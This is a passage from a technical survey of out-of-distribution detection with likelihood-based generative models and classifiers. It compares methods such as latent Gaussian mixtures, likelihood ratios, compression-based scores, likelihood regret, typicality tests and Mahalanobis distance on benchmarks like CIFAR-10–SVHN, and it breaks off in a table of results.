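If training does not separate the classes enough to affect the likelihood, a designer can impose the separation. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, gave VAEs and Glow models a latent distribution of several fixed Gaussians and assigned each training image to one of them by its label. At test time, the models scored images under the whole mixture, without a label.

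They argue that because a flow is continuous and invertible, it must leave some density between two separate clusters when it maps a single Gaussian onto them. Using two latent Gaussians, one for each cluster, avoids the need for this connecting density.

They illustrated this with two-dimensional clusters centred at −3.5 and 3.5 on the horizontal axis and OOD points packed tightly around the origin. A flow with a single latent Gaussian gave the OOD points an average log-likelihood of −4.87, not far below the −3.25 for points in the clusters. With two Gaussians, the OOD average was −40.11. The true log-density at the origin is about −13.7, so the single-Gaussian flow overestimated the density there and the two-Gaussian flow underestimated it. The improvement in detection was therefore partly due to the two-Gaussian flow's underestimate.

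On images, they first trained on only two FashionMNIST classes, trousers and sneakers, and measured the average log-likelihood of MNIST digits in nats:

| Latent distribution and training classes | VAE | Glow |
|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian, both classes | −1,648 | −1,372 |
| One Gaussian, trousers only | −1,977 | −1,792 |
| One Gaussian, sneakers only | −1,578 | −1,595 |
| Two Gaussians, both classes | −2,822 | −2,680 |

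The two-Gaussian models assigned the digits lower likelihoods than the clothing, while the single-Gaussian models trained on both classes assigned them higher ones. Training on a single class helped much less. This matters for generative classifiers in their most literal form, with a separate model for each class, because restricting the training data to sneakers does not by itself make a digit unlikely.

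The size of the improvement reflects the distance between the Gaussians. In Glow, their means were at −50 and 50 on one latent coordinate, each with a variance of 1. An image halfway between them is 50 standard deviations from each mean, which lowers its log-likelihood by 50²/2, or 1,250 nats. The digits' log-likelihood fell by 1,308 nats on average, consistent with landing between the two classes. Scoring a sneaker as a pair of trousers would lower its log-likelihood by about 5,000 nats, compared with the 14 nats needed for confident classification.

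Such a detector depends heavily on where a few latent coordinates place an unfamiliar image. If the image lands close to a class mean, its likelihood barely falls. Kamoi and Kobayashi found weaker effects as the data became more varied. With four FashionMNIST classes, the mixture still reduced the likelihoods of the MNIST digits, but by less. For CIFAR-10, they found even a single class too diverse, so they divided the airplanes and the deer into four clusters each and trained on one cluster of each. SVHN likelihoods fell clearly for the VAE but only slightly for Glow, and the SVHN images landed near the training images in latent space.

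They report histograms and average likelihoods rather than AUROCs, and they did not train on either full dataset because that would have required a large number of clusters. Their results show that the latent distribution can change the ranking, but not that a label for each of ten varied classes is enough to correct it on CIFAR-10–SVHN.

### Hybrid flows

Another approach is to train one network for density and classification together. *Hybrid Models with Deep and Invertible Features*, which Nalisnick and four colleagues published in 2019, places a linear classifier on top of a flow's latent output z. Training maximises

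log p(y|x) + λ log p(x)

where λ sets the weight of the density. The model has only a marginal density, not one for each class, so it is not a generative classifier in the strict sense. But the labels can still influence p(x), because both parts share the flow.

Nalisnick's team reported a clear separation in two tests, both with λ = 1/D. A model trained on MNIST digits scored 1.26 BPD on them and 6.13 BPD on NotMNIST, which contains images of letters. A model trained on SVHN scored 2.40 BPD on house numbers and 6.16 BPD on CIFAR-10. Their detector rejects an image only if its density is below that of the least likely training image. For rejected images, it outputs the class frequencies from the training data instead of a prediction. The average entropy of its output on the letters was 2.30 nats, almost exactly ln 10, so it must have rejected nearly all of them.

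Neither test shows that the labels helped. Flows trained on SVHN assign lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10 even without labels. The classification loss alone did not produce a useful density model. With λ = 0, the SVHN model scored 15.40 BPD on SVHN and 15.20 on CIFAR-10. Nalisnick's team acknowledged that in other settings, out-of-distribution inputs could receive higher likelihoods than in-distribution ones, which could make their rejection rule fail.

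### Weighting classification with an information bottleneck

Ardizzone, Mackowiak and colleagues (2020), in *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification*, built a true generative classifier with an adjustable balance. The information bottleneck is a principle for training a network to keep what helps to predict the label and to discard everything else about the input. A flow discards nothing, because it is invertible. They therefore add a tiny amount of Gaussian noise to the images and measure how much the noisy latent output reveals about the clean image. As the noise shrinks, the objective reduces to a loss with two terms, averaged over the training images:

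loss = −log p(x) − β log p(y|x)

The network also learns the mean of each class's latent Gaussian. With β = 0, the model ignores the labels. With β = 1, the two terms add up to −log p(x, y), which is the ordinary class-conditional negative log-likelihood plus a constant. Larger values of β push the classes apart. The reweighted loss of Fetaya and colleagues has the same form, with β = 3,073 for CIFAR-10.

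Ardizzone and colleagues explain that β = 1 classifies so poorly because it draws each image towards the mean of its own class but doesn't push it away from the other classes' means, so all the means tend to collapse together. They trained models on CIFAR-10 and tested detection against four other sets: CIFAR-10 images with rotated colours, CIFAR-10 images with slight noise, randomly coloured line drawings of the CIFAR-10 classes, and shrunken ImageNet photographs. The last five columns give AUROCs.

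| Training | Classification error | BPD | Colours | Drawings | Noise | ImageNet | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels, β = 0 | – | 4.80 | 0.707 | 0.857 | 0.911 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| Class-conditional likelihood, β = 1 | 61.8% | 4.81 | 0.707 | 0.833 | 0.910 | 0.558 | 0.739 |
| β = 3,072 | 10.3% | 5.25 | 0.788 | 0.673 | 0.772 | 0.546 | 0.688 |
| Classification only | 8.7% | 17.27 | 0.570 | 0.903 | 0.502 | 0.544 | 0.613 |

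Adding labels through the ordinary class-conditional likelihood did not improve detection; the mean AUROC went from 0.745 to 0.739. Fixing the class means on a sphere to keep them apart reduced the error to 40.0% and gave a mean AUROC of 0.740. A strong emphasis on classification made the model far more accurate and improved the detection of rotated colours, but weakened detection on the other three sets.

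The results on CIFAR-100 were similar. Ardizzone and colleagues obtained a mean AUROC of 0.700 without labels and 0.703 with the class-conditional likelihood, although the second model misclassified 97.9% of the images, close to the 99% expected from random guessing. A model trained with more emphasis on classification misclassified 42.6% and had a lower AUROC of 0.683.

The tests did not include CIFAR-10–SVHN, so these figures are weak evidence about that pair. The score also differs from a plain likelihood threshold because it rejects images with unusually high likelihoods as well as those with unusually low ones. Three of the four test sets show the same classes as the training data in a different style. Only the shrunken ImageNet photographs have new content, and every model was close to chance on them.

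### The same design on ImageNet

Mackowiak and colleagues scaled the information-bottleneck flow up to ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and a network modelled on ResNet-50. They measured detection on photographs they had corrupted in 15 ways, such as adding noise, blur or artificial snow. Their β is on a different scale from the one above.

| β | Accuracy | BPD | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no labels) | – | 2.59 | 0.775 |
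| 1 | 67.3% | 4.34 | 0.756 |
| 2 | 71.7% | 6.14 | 0.736 |
| 8 | 74.6% | 12.35 | 0.659 |
| 32 | 76.2% | 22.68 | 0.558 |
| Classification only | 76.3% | 47.01 | 0.442 |

(The paper prints a mean of 0.679 for β = 1, but its 15 individual results average 0.756, which also fits the trend.)

Detection worsened steadily as the weight on classification increased. Mackowiak and colleagues consider β = 2 the best compromise because the model then detects many corruptions and its accuracy is within six percentage points of the ResNet's. At this setting, the AUROC is 0.985 for impulse noise (random extreme pixel values) but only 0.309 for snow.

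The snow result is worse than chance even though the test has two thresholds. Mackowiak and colleagues describe the test as cutting off equal shares of the training images at the top and bottom of the likelihood range. An AUROC far below 0.5 therefore means snowy photographs tended to fall nearer the middle of that range than ordinary ones.

They also measured how wide an area of the image affects each network output. For β up to 4, this area was only about 64 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, which is the width the network's downsampling would produce without further spatial processing. With more weight on classification, the area grew towards the size of a ResNet's. This fits the finding that likelihoods depend on local detail, and it suggests that labels alone have so little influence because a model can reach a good likelihood without using information about whole objects.

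All the OOD images in this experiment are damaged photographs of objects from the model's 1,000 classes. The experiment therefore measures sensitivity to image quality and does not test how the model treats objects outside those classes.

### Diffusion and autoregressive classifiers

Recent generative classifiers are much more accurate, and research on them mostly concerns accuracy under distribution shift. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained diffusion models on images and an autoregressive model on text. The diffusion classifier adds noise to an image, uses the model to remove it under each possible label, and picks the label with the smallest average error.

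Their explanation starts from the fact that a generative model has to account for the whole input, which is also what weakens the likelihood as a detector. A discriminative classifier can stop learning once a shortcut, such as the background behind a bird, predicts most of the training labels, but a generative model must also describe the bird. On Waterbirds, a benchmark in which backgrounds usually match the species, the generative classifier was 79.4% accurate on the hardest group of images, compared with 32.9% for the best discriminative method. It also had the highest accuracy under shift on the other four benchmarks, though on CelebA it led by only 69.4% to 68.9%.

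Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk (2026) found similar advantages for an autoregressive model in *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification*. The model converts an image into 256 discrete codes (tokens), each representing part of the picture. It can predict the tokens in any order, and the classifier averages log p(x|y) over several random orders. Using 20 orders instead of one raised ImageNet accuracy from 67.0% to 76.9%. The table compares their largest model with a diffusion classifier and with DINOv2, a strong discriminative model. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong.

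| Model | ImageNet | Sketches | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-order autoregressive | 81.3% | 45.9% | 23.3% |
| Diffusion (DiT) | 77.2% | 36.7% | 15.3% |
| DINOv2 | 82.7% | 35.4% | 34.5% |

Not every generative classifier has this advantage. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) tested a model that predicts images from coarse to fine and found no noticeable benefit on most shifted datasets. Mackowiak and colleagues' flows were less accurate than a ResNet on corrupted photographs at every value of β.

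In their main experiments, Li, Kumar and Pathak, like Sudakov and colleagues, use "out-of-distribution" to mean shifted images that still have a correct label, and they measure accuracy. A model's accuracy on sketches does not indicate what score it would assign to an image of a house number.

The scores that make these classifiers accurate also differ from the pixel likelihoods behind the paradox. The autoregressive model scores tokens, and DiT scores a compressed version of the image. Sudakov and colleagues report that diffusion classifiers work better with equal weights on all noise levels than with the weights that give a bound on the likelihood. Their model classifies better with the average of log p(x|y) over orders than with an estimate of the likelihood. A threshold on either score would need to be tested separately for out-of-distribution detection.

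One of their measurements suggests local detail would still be a problem. They measured how well each token identifies the class as the model sees more tokens. Accuracy peaked after about 70 of the 256 tokens and then declined, probably because the model can predict later tokens from their neighbours without identifying what the image shows. Those later tokens still count towards the total likelihood.

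Raonić and colleagues tested out-of-distribution detection with their joint diffusion model of images and labels. Supplying a label did not by itself undo the reversal on CIFAR-10–SVHN.

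## Correcting pixel-level likelihoods

Class labels barely change a pixel-level likelihood, so a detector that still uses one must compute a different score from it. Most corrections compare the likelihood with a second quantity, such as the likelihood under another model or the size of a compressed file. Each correction adds something the original detector did not have, and that addition alone may account for part of any improvement.

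### Dividing by a background model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat an image as a background part and a semantic part that arise independently. They train a second model, p₀, to describe only the background, and score each image by

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

A low score marks an image as OOD. If both models describe the background equally well, its contribution cancels.

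The background model has the same architecture as the main one but trains on corrupted images, in which each pixel value changes to a random other value with probability μ. Rates between 0.1 and 0.2 usually worked well. Corruption at this level damages shapes but leaves large flat areas predictable. With μ = 0.1, the background model can give a black pixel in a black area a probability of at most about 0.9, while the main model can give it a probability near 1. The pixel then adds −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats, to the score. Six hundred such pixels add 63 nats, much less than the 611 nats by which digits outscored clothing under Glow.

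With PixelCNN++, the ratio raised the average AUROC over ten runs from 0.089 to 0.994 on FashionMNIST–MNIST, and from 0.095 to 0.930 on CIFAR-10–SVHN. The improvement was smaller on bacterial DNA sequences, where unfamiliar classes closely resemble familiar ones, from 0.626 to 0.755.

If OOD images follow the background model p₀, then p₀(x)/p(x) is the density ratio r(x), which gives the best possible ranking. Like r(x), the score is the same in any coordinates. But p₀ is a guess about what OOD images look like, determined by the choice of corruption.

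Ren and colleagues also used OOD data to choose μ and the strength of a penalty on large network weights. They tuned on NotMNIST letters for FashionMNIST and on grey versions of CIFAR-10's own images for CIFAR-10, which kept the final test data separate. Tuning μ alone gave 0.973 on FashionMNIST–MNIST and 0.931 on CIFAR-10–SVHN, so most of the gain does not depend on the weight penalty. They say simulated OOD data can replace real examples in the tuning.

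### Combining the ratio with a generative classifier

A generative classifier can use the same correction by replacing log p(x) with its largest class-conditional likelihood:

log p(x|y*) − log p₀(x)

The background term is the same for every class, so it changes the rejection decision but not the predicted class. Each class can still have its own threshold.

Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, tested a closely related score on requests to dialogue systems. They used the classifier's marginal likelihood and a background model, which was a small language model trained without labels on sentences in which each word had a 50% chance of being replaced by a random word.

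Their experiments separate the effect of the labels from that of the ratio. For ROSTD, a dataset they created, annotators wrote about 4,600 requests outside the system's 12 classes. In SNIPS, the OOD requests came from classes left out of training. For each dataset, the table gives AUROCs using the best of three ways to choose replacement words.

| Score | ROSTD | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, no labels | 0.954 | 0.817 |
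| Ratio, no labels | 0.964 | 0.940 |
| Likelihood, generative classifier | 0.974 | 0.852 |
| Ratio, generative classifier | 0.982 | 0.958 |

Labels helped more than the ratio on ROSTD, while the ratio helped much more on SNIPS. Using them together gave the best result on both datasets. Without labels, however, two of the three choices of replacement words lowered the AUROC on ROSTD, to 0.947 and 0.936.

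These results may not carry over to pixels. The plain likelihood already ranked both text datasets in the right order, so there was no reversal to correct. A label also makes up a larger share of the log-likelihood for a short sentence than for an image. The requests average about seven words, so if each word contributes 4 nats, the label's maximum contribution of ln 12, or 2.5 nats, is about 9% of the total. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, the corresponding figure is 0.03%. In a pixel-level generative classifier, nearly all the improvement would therefore have to come from the ratio.

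### Subtracting the compressed size

A general-purpose image compressor can take the place of the background model. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, compress each image without loss and divide the file size in bits, excluding the header, by the number of input values. Calling the result L(x), they compute

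S(x) = −(1/D) log₂ p(x) − L(x)

Here a high score marks an image as OOD. The first term is the model's BPD, so S is how many more bits per value the model needs than the compressor. Since a compressor that uses b bits corresponds to a model with probability 2⁻ᵇ, this is again a likelihood ratio.

The following numbers are invented to show the calculation:

| Invented image | Model BPD | Compressed size per value | S |
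|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 3.4 | 4.2 | −0.8 |
| House number | 2.4 | 2.6 | −0.2 |
| Plain grey | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Static | 9.4 | 8.1 | 1.3 |

A likelihood threshold that accepts the photograph also accepts the house number and the grey image. If 99% of training photographs have S below −0.5, a threshold at −0.5 accepts the photograph and rejects the other three images. Serrà and colleagues also suggest zero as a natural threshold, because above zero the compressor does better than the trained model, but this threshold would accept the invented house number.

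The result depends on the compressor. If a weaker one needed 4.5 bits per value for the photograph and 3.4 for the house number, their scores would be −1.1 and −1.0, and the gap would almost vanish. Something similar happened in the real experiments with Glow:

| Compressor | FashionMNIST–MNIST | CIFAR-10–SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| PNG | 0.841 | 0.787 |
| JPEG2000 | 0.493 | 0.974 |
| FLIF | 0.997 | 0.950 |

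JPEG2000 was the best choice for one pair and no better than chance for the other. Plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.083 on CIFAR-10–SVHN. Serrà and colleagues don't give a value for FashionMNIST–MNIST, but Kirichenko and colleagues' Glow model scored 0.133 on that pair.

Their results also allow a test of how much the density contributes. They list AUROCs for L alone, with larger files counted as more unfamiliar. Subtracting these values from one gives the AUROC of a detector that has no learned density and simply rejects images with small files. The table compares it with the other scores for Glow trained on CIFAR-10. (The appendix labels this comparison as PNG, but the corrected scores match the FLIF results.)

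| OOD data | Likelihood | Small file | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.923 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.517 | 0.736 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.586 | 0.863 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.644 | 0.931 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

On SVHN, file size accounts for almost all of the improvement, and the corrected score with PixelCNN++ was only 0.929. The density matters much more on faces and traffic signs, where neither the likelihood nor the file size works well alone but their difference does. CIFAR-10–SVHN is therefore a poor test of whether the correction makes good use of the density.

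The CIFAR-100 result is inflated because Serrà and colleagues compared OOD test images with the model's own training images. By that measure, even CIFAR-10 test images had an AUROC of 0.618 instead of 0.5. With PixelCNN++, the AUROC was close to chance for CIFAR-10 test images (0.514) and only 0.535 for CIFAR-100.

They also report that larger Glow models work better, with the AUROC on SVHN rising from 0.765 to 0.783 and then 0.950. They say they used PNG for this comparison, but the last value again matches the result with FLIF. With PNG, the same model reached only 0.787, so most of the apparent benefit of size probably comes from a change of compressor.

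*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) extends the complexity correction to diffusion models. It finds that image complexity strongly affects the parts of the likelihood bound from low noise levels, and reports detection performance comparable to the best methods based on generative models.

### Refitting the encoder of a VAE

Xiao, Yan and Amit, in *Likelihood Regret* (2020), found that both corrections can fail on VAEs and proposed a score that uses the encoder. Let q be the encoder's distribution over codes for image x, and B(x, q) the lower bound on log p(x) used in training. At test time, they keep the decoder fixed and search for the distribution q̂ that gives the highest bound for that one image. The score is the improvement:

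regret(x) = B(x, q̂) − B(x, q)

A trained encoder's output should already be close to optimal for familiar images, so a large regret marks an image as OOD. The method needs no outside data or second model, but it has to run an optimisation for every test image. In the reported experiments, this took less than 0.3 seconds per image, about as long as estimating the likelihood.

The table gives AUROCs for VAEs.

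| Score | FashionMNIST–MNIST | CIFAR-10–SVHN | CIFAR-10–noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.201 | 0.193 | 1.000 |
| Background-model ratio | 0.924 | 0.265 | 1.000 |
| Compression, PNG | 0.946 | 0.912 | 0.032 |
| Compression, JPEG2000 | 0.553 | 0.908 | 0.054 |
| Regret, encoder refitted | 0.988 | 0.875 | 0.994 |
| Regret, encoder and decoder refitted | 0.124 | 0.195 | 0.002 |

The compression correction had the highest AUROC on CIFAR-10–SVHN but accepted random noise, which plain likelihood had detected perfectly. The VAE's BPD was only 1.86 higher for noise than for photographs, while the difference in compressed size was larger, so subtracting compressed size ranked noise as more in-distribution than photographs. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the background ratio fails because the VAE's short code smooths out individual pixels, which weakens the contrast between the two models.

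Regret avoided such failures in their tests, but it was weaker on images with textures like CIFAR-10's, with an AUROC of 0.714 on CelebA and 0.691 on LSUN, a set of scene photographs. It also works only if the refitting is limited. When the decoder was refitted too, the VAE could fit almost any single image, and the AUROC fell below 0.2 on both standard pairs.

The gain does not come from a better estimate of the density. For any q, the bound satisfies

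log p(x) = B(x, q) + KL(q ‖ p(z|x))

where p(z|x) is the correct distribution over codes z for image x under the fixed decoder. Subtracting one bound from the other cancels log p(x), which leaves

regret(x) = KL(q ‖ p(z|x)) − KL(q̂ ‖ p(z|x))

Regret therefore measures how much refitting can reduce the encoder's error. An unfamiliar image can have a high density and still receive a high regret, because the encoder never learned to handle it. A flow has no separate encoder to refit, so this version of the score does not apply to Glow.

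### Penalising disagreement between models

Choi and colleagues looked for unfamiliarity in the differences between separately trained models. They trained five models on the same data from different random starting points and combined their log-likelihoods into a score based on the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC):

WAIC(x) = mean of log p(x) − variance of log p(x)

The only extra computation is training and running four more models. AUROC rose from 0.075 to 1.000 on CIFAR-10–SVHN with Glow and from 0.423 to 0.766 on FashionMNIST–MNIST with VAEs.

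The variance can outweigh the mean because it is squared. If the models agreed perfectly on CIFAR-10, a standard deviation of 48 nats (0.023 BPD) on SVHN would produce a penalty of 2,304, enough to cancel SVHN's 2,289-nat advantage. Switching from nats to bits can also change the ranking, because it multiplies the mean by 1.44 but the variance by 2.08.

This sensitivity may explain why other teams obtained much worse results. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, trained five Glow models and found that the scores of SVHN images overlapped with or exceeded those of CIFAR-10 images. Changing the optimiser and stopping training early did not help. With five models, Ren and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.221 on FashionMNIST–MNIST, which was better than the 0.089 for plain likelihood, but the ranking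 was still reversed.

Choi and colleagues themselves doubted that the score should work. In a simulation with Gaussian data, it fell steadily with distance from the centre, as the likelihood does, so it could not identify points too close to the centre to be typical. They suggest that the likelihoods of very different images depend heavily on a model's starting point and settings. If so, the score relies on the densities being unstable outside the training data, and nothing in the training controls how unstable they will be.

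### Testing a batch instead of one image

Nalisnick and colleagues used the idea of a typical set to build a test for a batch of M images. It compares the batch's average negative log-likelihood with the model's entropy H and rejects the whole batch if

| −(1/M) Σ log p(xₘ) − H | > ε

Because of the absolute value, the test can reject a batch for unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. They estimated H as the average negative log-likelihood of the training images. To set ε, they drew 50 random batches of size M from held-out familiar images, computed the left-hand side for each, and took the 99th percentile. The table gives the share of OOD batches that the test rejected. The test also rejected between 1% and 5% of familiar batches.

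| Model and dataset pair | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, FashionMNIST–MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST–MNIST | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| VAE, FashionMNIST–MNIST | 37% | 94% | 96% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10–SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST–NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Serrà and colleagues list 0.14 and 0.42 as AUROCs in their comparison of methods, which makes the test look worse than chance. These numbers are actually rejection rates for batches of two, at a false rejection rate of 1% to 2%.

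Larger batches help because averaging reduces random variation but leaves the gap between the datasets unchanged. If the log-likelihoods are roughly normal, the CIFAR-10 results of Fetaya and colleagues suggest a standard deviation of about 1,240 nats between images. The gap of 2,289 nats is then 1.8 standard deviations for one image, 2.6 for the average of two and 5.8 for the average of ten. The 1% threshold is about 2.6 standard deviations, so the test should detect about half of the pairs and nearly all batches of ten, close to the observed 42% and 100%.

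This test relies on knowing that all the images in a batch come from the same source. That may be true for a camera that has moved to a new site, but not for a website that receives images from many users. One house number among nine photographs shifts the average by only about 229 nats, while the average of ten photographs has a standard deviation of about 390 nats, so the test would usually miss it. For single images, Serrà and colleagues tried a similar two-sided score with Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and got an AUROC of 0.845 for SVHN but 0.458 for CelebA.

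The test also fails when familiar and unfamiliar images have similar likelihoods. On CIFAR-10–CIFAR-100, it rejected only about 20% of OOD batches, even with 150 images in each. The two datasets have no class labels in common, although Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the failure to CIFAR-10 being a subset of CIFAR-100. A simpler explanation is that Glow gives similar likelihoods to equally simple photographs. For a Glow model trained on CelebA, the average likelihood of CIFAR-10 images was closer to the training average than that of new faces, so no threshold on this distance could have rejected the CIFAR-10 images without also rejecting the faces.

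Bhumika, Vidhya and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, replace the single likelihood with many. A probabilistic circuit builds a joint distribution out of simple distributions over single variables, which it combines through products and weighted sums. Each node in the circuit gives the probability of some subset of the variables. The method collects these probabilities into a vector v(x) and measures how far the average over a batch of T inputs is from its expected value μ under the circuit:

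Δ = ‖ μ − (1/T) Σ v(xₜ) ‖

Two batches with the same average likelihood can still differ at individual nodes, and those nodes show which variables have changed. If Σ_P is the covariance matrix of v(x) under the circuit, an approximate threshold is

τ² = tr(Σ_P)/T + (z/T) √(2 tr(Σ_P²))

where z is 2.33 for a false rejection rate of 1%. For suitably structured circuits, one can calculate μ and Σ_P exactly, so the test needs no held-out familiar data.

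That convenience depends on the circuit modeling the training distribution accurately. The threshold shrinks as the batch grows, but any mismatch between the two distributions stays the same. With a large enough batch, the test may therefore reject familiar data, which calibration on held-out images would help prevent. The method also handles only discrete variables, and it cannot detect a change that leaves the average at every selected node the same. Bhumika and colleagues report better detection than likelihood and typicality baselines on MNIST and tabular data, so the method's performance on CIFAR-10–SVHN remains an open question.

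### Training on known outliers

A designer who has examples of OOD images can train the density to give them lower likelihoods. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, first trained PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 as usual. They then continued for two epochs with a margin loss on the difference in log-likelihood between familiar images and a separate set of outliers. Such a loss has the general form

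loss = max(0, m − log p(x_in) + log p(x_out))

It is zero once the familiar image leads by at least the margin m, and otherwise pushes the two likelihoods apart.

On CIFAR-10–SVHN, the AUROC rose from 0.158 to 0.758. This corrects the reversal, but the detector is still weak: its FPR@95 fell only from 98.8% to 86.9%. In the comparison by Serrà and colleagues, outlier exposure with a discriminative classifier reached an AUROC of 0.984 on the same pair. On CIFAR-10–CIFAR-100, it reached 0.933, compared with 0.685 for the density model. The outliers evidently contain useful information that a pixel-level density uses poorly.

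Success also depends on which outliers the designer has. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, lowering the likelihood of face images did not correct the likelihood of house-number images.

### Adding noise according to similarity

Kim and Yoon turned their observation that noise undoes the reversal into a detector, which they call Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM). They add noise to every image and use a second network to decide how much. The method has four steps:

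1. Pass the training images through a network already trained on a large image collection such as ImageNet, and store the resulting feature vectors in a memory bank.
2. Compute the features of the test image and find λ, the highest cosine similarity to any stored vector.
3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation (1 − λ)α to the test image, where α sets the overall strength.
4. Score the noisy image by its log-likelihood under the flow, and reject it if the score is low.

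The flow itself needs no further training. Without the noise, Kim and Yoon's Glow had AUROCs of 0.081 on CIFAR-10–SVHN and 0.736 on FashionMNIST–MNIST. They report that SPEM puts the likelihoods in the expected order on all ten dataset pairs they tested.

One of their own experiments suggests that the flow contributes little to this result. They discarded the test image after computing λ and gave the flow only noise of the chosen strength, so the flow received information about the image only through λ. Detection was about as good as before.

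This can work because small differences in similarity can become large differences in likelihood. The average log-likelihood that any model assigns to noise cannot exceed the negative of the noise's entropy. Doubling the noise's standard deviation raises its entropy by ln 2 for each input value, or 2,129 nats for a 32 × 32 colour image. This lowers the limit on the average log-likelihood by almost as much as the whole gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

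Kim and Yoon describe the similarity as a way to control the noise, not as a score. But if the flow ranks images almost as well without the images as input, most of the ability to detect unfamiliar content must come from the pretrained features and the memory bank. Using λ directly as the score is the natural comparison, since it would show whether the pixel-level density adds anything.

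## Fitting class-conditional densities to learned features

Kim and Yoon's noise detector seems to work mostly because of its pretrained features, so a generative classifier could drop the pixel density and model p(z|y) instead, where z is the vector of features that a trained network computes from image x. The features are usually the activations just before the network's final classification layer. The rejection rule stays the same, with log p(z|y) in place of log p(x|y).

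### How much the class matters in feature space

A difference of 14 nats is enough for near-certain classification, but it is only about 1% of the spread in pixel log-likelihood between CIFAR-10 photographs. In feature space, the class can matter much more. Suppose the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution in 512 dimensions, the size of the feature vector in ResNet-18, a small convolutional network. The log-densities of a class's own images then have a standard deviation of √(512/2), or 16 nats, and 14 nats is almost 90% of that. Training a classifier also does little to preserve background detail, which dominates pixel likelihoods.

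On CIFAR-10–SVHN, modelling learned features instead of pixels is enough to undo the reversal. Ding and colleagues' pixel-level diffusion model assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN, but a second model, which they fitted to the features of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, assigned higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10. Järve and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.933 on this pair with a similar feature model, whereas Glow models of pixels had scored about 0.08.

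### The Mahalanobis score

The best-known feature-space detector uses a much simpler density. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, take an ordinary trained classifier and fit a Gaussian to the features of each class, without retraining the network. Each class has its own mean μ_y, the average of its training features. All classes share one covariance matrix Σ, the average of (z − μ_y)(z − μ_y)ᵀ over the training images, with y the class of each image. The class-conditional log-density is then

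log p(z|y) = −½ (z − μ_y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_y) − ½ ln det(2πΣ)

The product (z − μ_y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_y) is the squared Mahalanobis distance from z to the class mean. The score M(x) is the negative of this squared distance for the nearest class:

M(x) = max over y of −(z − μ_y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_y)

Because the classes share Σ, the last term of the log-density is a constant C for every class and every image. If y* is the nearest class, then

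log p(z|y*) = ½ M(x) + C

The Mahalanobis score is therefore the largest class-conditional log-likelihood, up to a factor of two and the constant C, so the two rank all images identically. If each class had its own covariance, C would vary between classes, and the nearest class would not always be the one with the highest density.

Sharing the covariance also makes it easier to estimate. In 512 dimensions, a covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries. On CIFAR-10, a separate matrix for each class uses that class's 5,000 training images, while a shared matrix uses all 50,000.

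Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much the features normally vary in each direction, which Euclidean distance ignores. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another. A point 10 units from the mean in the wide direction has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1, while a point 5 units away in the narrow direction has one of 25, so the second point is far more unusual even though it is closer in Euclidean distance. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis score detected TinyImageNet, a set of shrunken ImageNet photographs, better than Euclidean distance or the top softmax probability did.

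Their reason for expecting Gaussian features comes from Bayes' rule. Inserting the Gaussian densities gives

ln p(y|z) = μ_yᵀ Σ⁻¹ z − ½ μ_yᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_y + ln p(y) + terms shared by all classes

The only quadratic term in z, −½ zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z, is the same for every class and cancels in the division. The remaining class scores are linear in z, as in a network's final softmax layer. Other distributions also lead to linear class scores, so this does not prove that the features are Gaussian. But picking the nearest class by Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as the softmax on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, so the fit is at least good enough for classification.

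Unlike the softmax, the density keeps the cancelled term, so it falls as z moves away from all the class means.

### What the add-ons contribute

Lee and colleagues improve the score in two ways. One is to change every pixel value by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the score, and then to score the altered image:

x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ M(x))

The other is to fit Gaussians to the activations at several depths of the network and take a weighted sum of the resulting scores. The table shows the effect on CIFAR-10–SVHN with a 34-layer ResNet. The middle column gives the share of SVHN images that each detector rejects when it rejects 5% of CIFAR-10 test images.

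| Score | SVHN rejected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 32.5% | 0.899 |
| Mahalanobis, last features only | 54.5% | 0.939 |
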